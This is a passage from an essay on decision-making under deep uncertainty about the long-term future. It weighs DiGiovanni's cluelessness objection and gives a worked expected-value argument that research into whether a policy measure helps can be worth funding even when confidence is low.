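Waiting can backfire too. A country that holds back from claiming resources in space may leave them to one with worse values, and a fund that saves for the future may come under the control of people with other aims. DiGiovanni argues that leaving the decision to later generations doesn't avoid cluelessness, because nobody can tell how doing so would affect lock-in overall.

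Research has the advantage that it can itself discover whether a measure is harmful. It needn't be perfect to be useful. Suppose researchers judge the sign correctly 80% of the time, and governments adopt the measure only if they approve. With a 60% chance that the measure helps, the expected gain is

0.6 × 0.8 × 3 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 3 = 1.2

points. If the chance is only 40%, the gain is still 0.6 points, whereas adopting the measure without research would lose 0.6 on average. In general, if p is the chance that the measure helps and a is the chance that researchers judge it correctly, following their advice does good on average whenever

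p + a > 1

At 80% accuracy, that requires only a 20% chance that the measure helps. So a person can be quite unsure about each proposal and still have reason to fund research on which ones to adopt.

The argument depends on researchers being right more often than wrong. If *a* could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, a measure with a 40% chance of helping has an expected value between −0.6 and 0.6 points even after the research, so we again can't tell whether it would do more good than harm. The argument also depends on governments rejecting measures that researchers advise against. A paper that describes how to secure permanent control may help someone do so, even if it advises against it. Researchers could test their judgement on smaller questions, such as whether expiry dates in past treaties led to better agreements or to conflict. Good results would be evidence of their accuracy over decades,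 though DiGiovanni would object that they are weak evidence of accuracy about the whole future.
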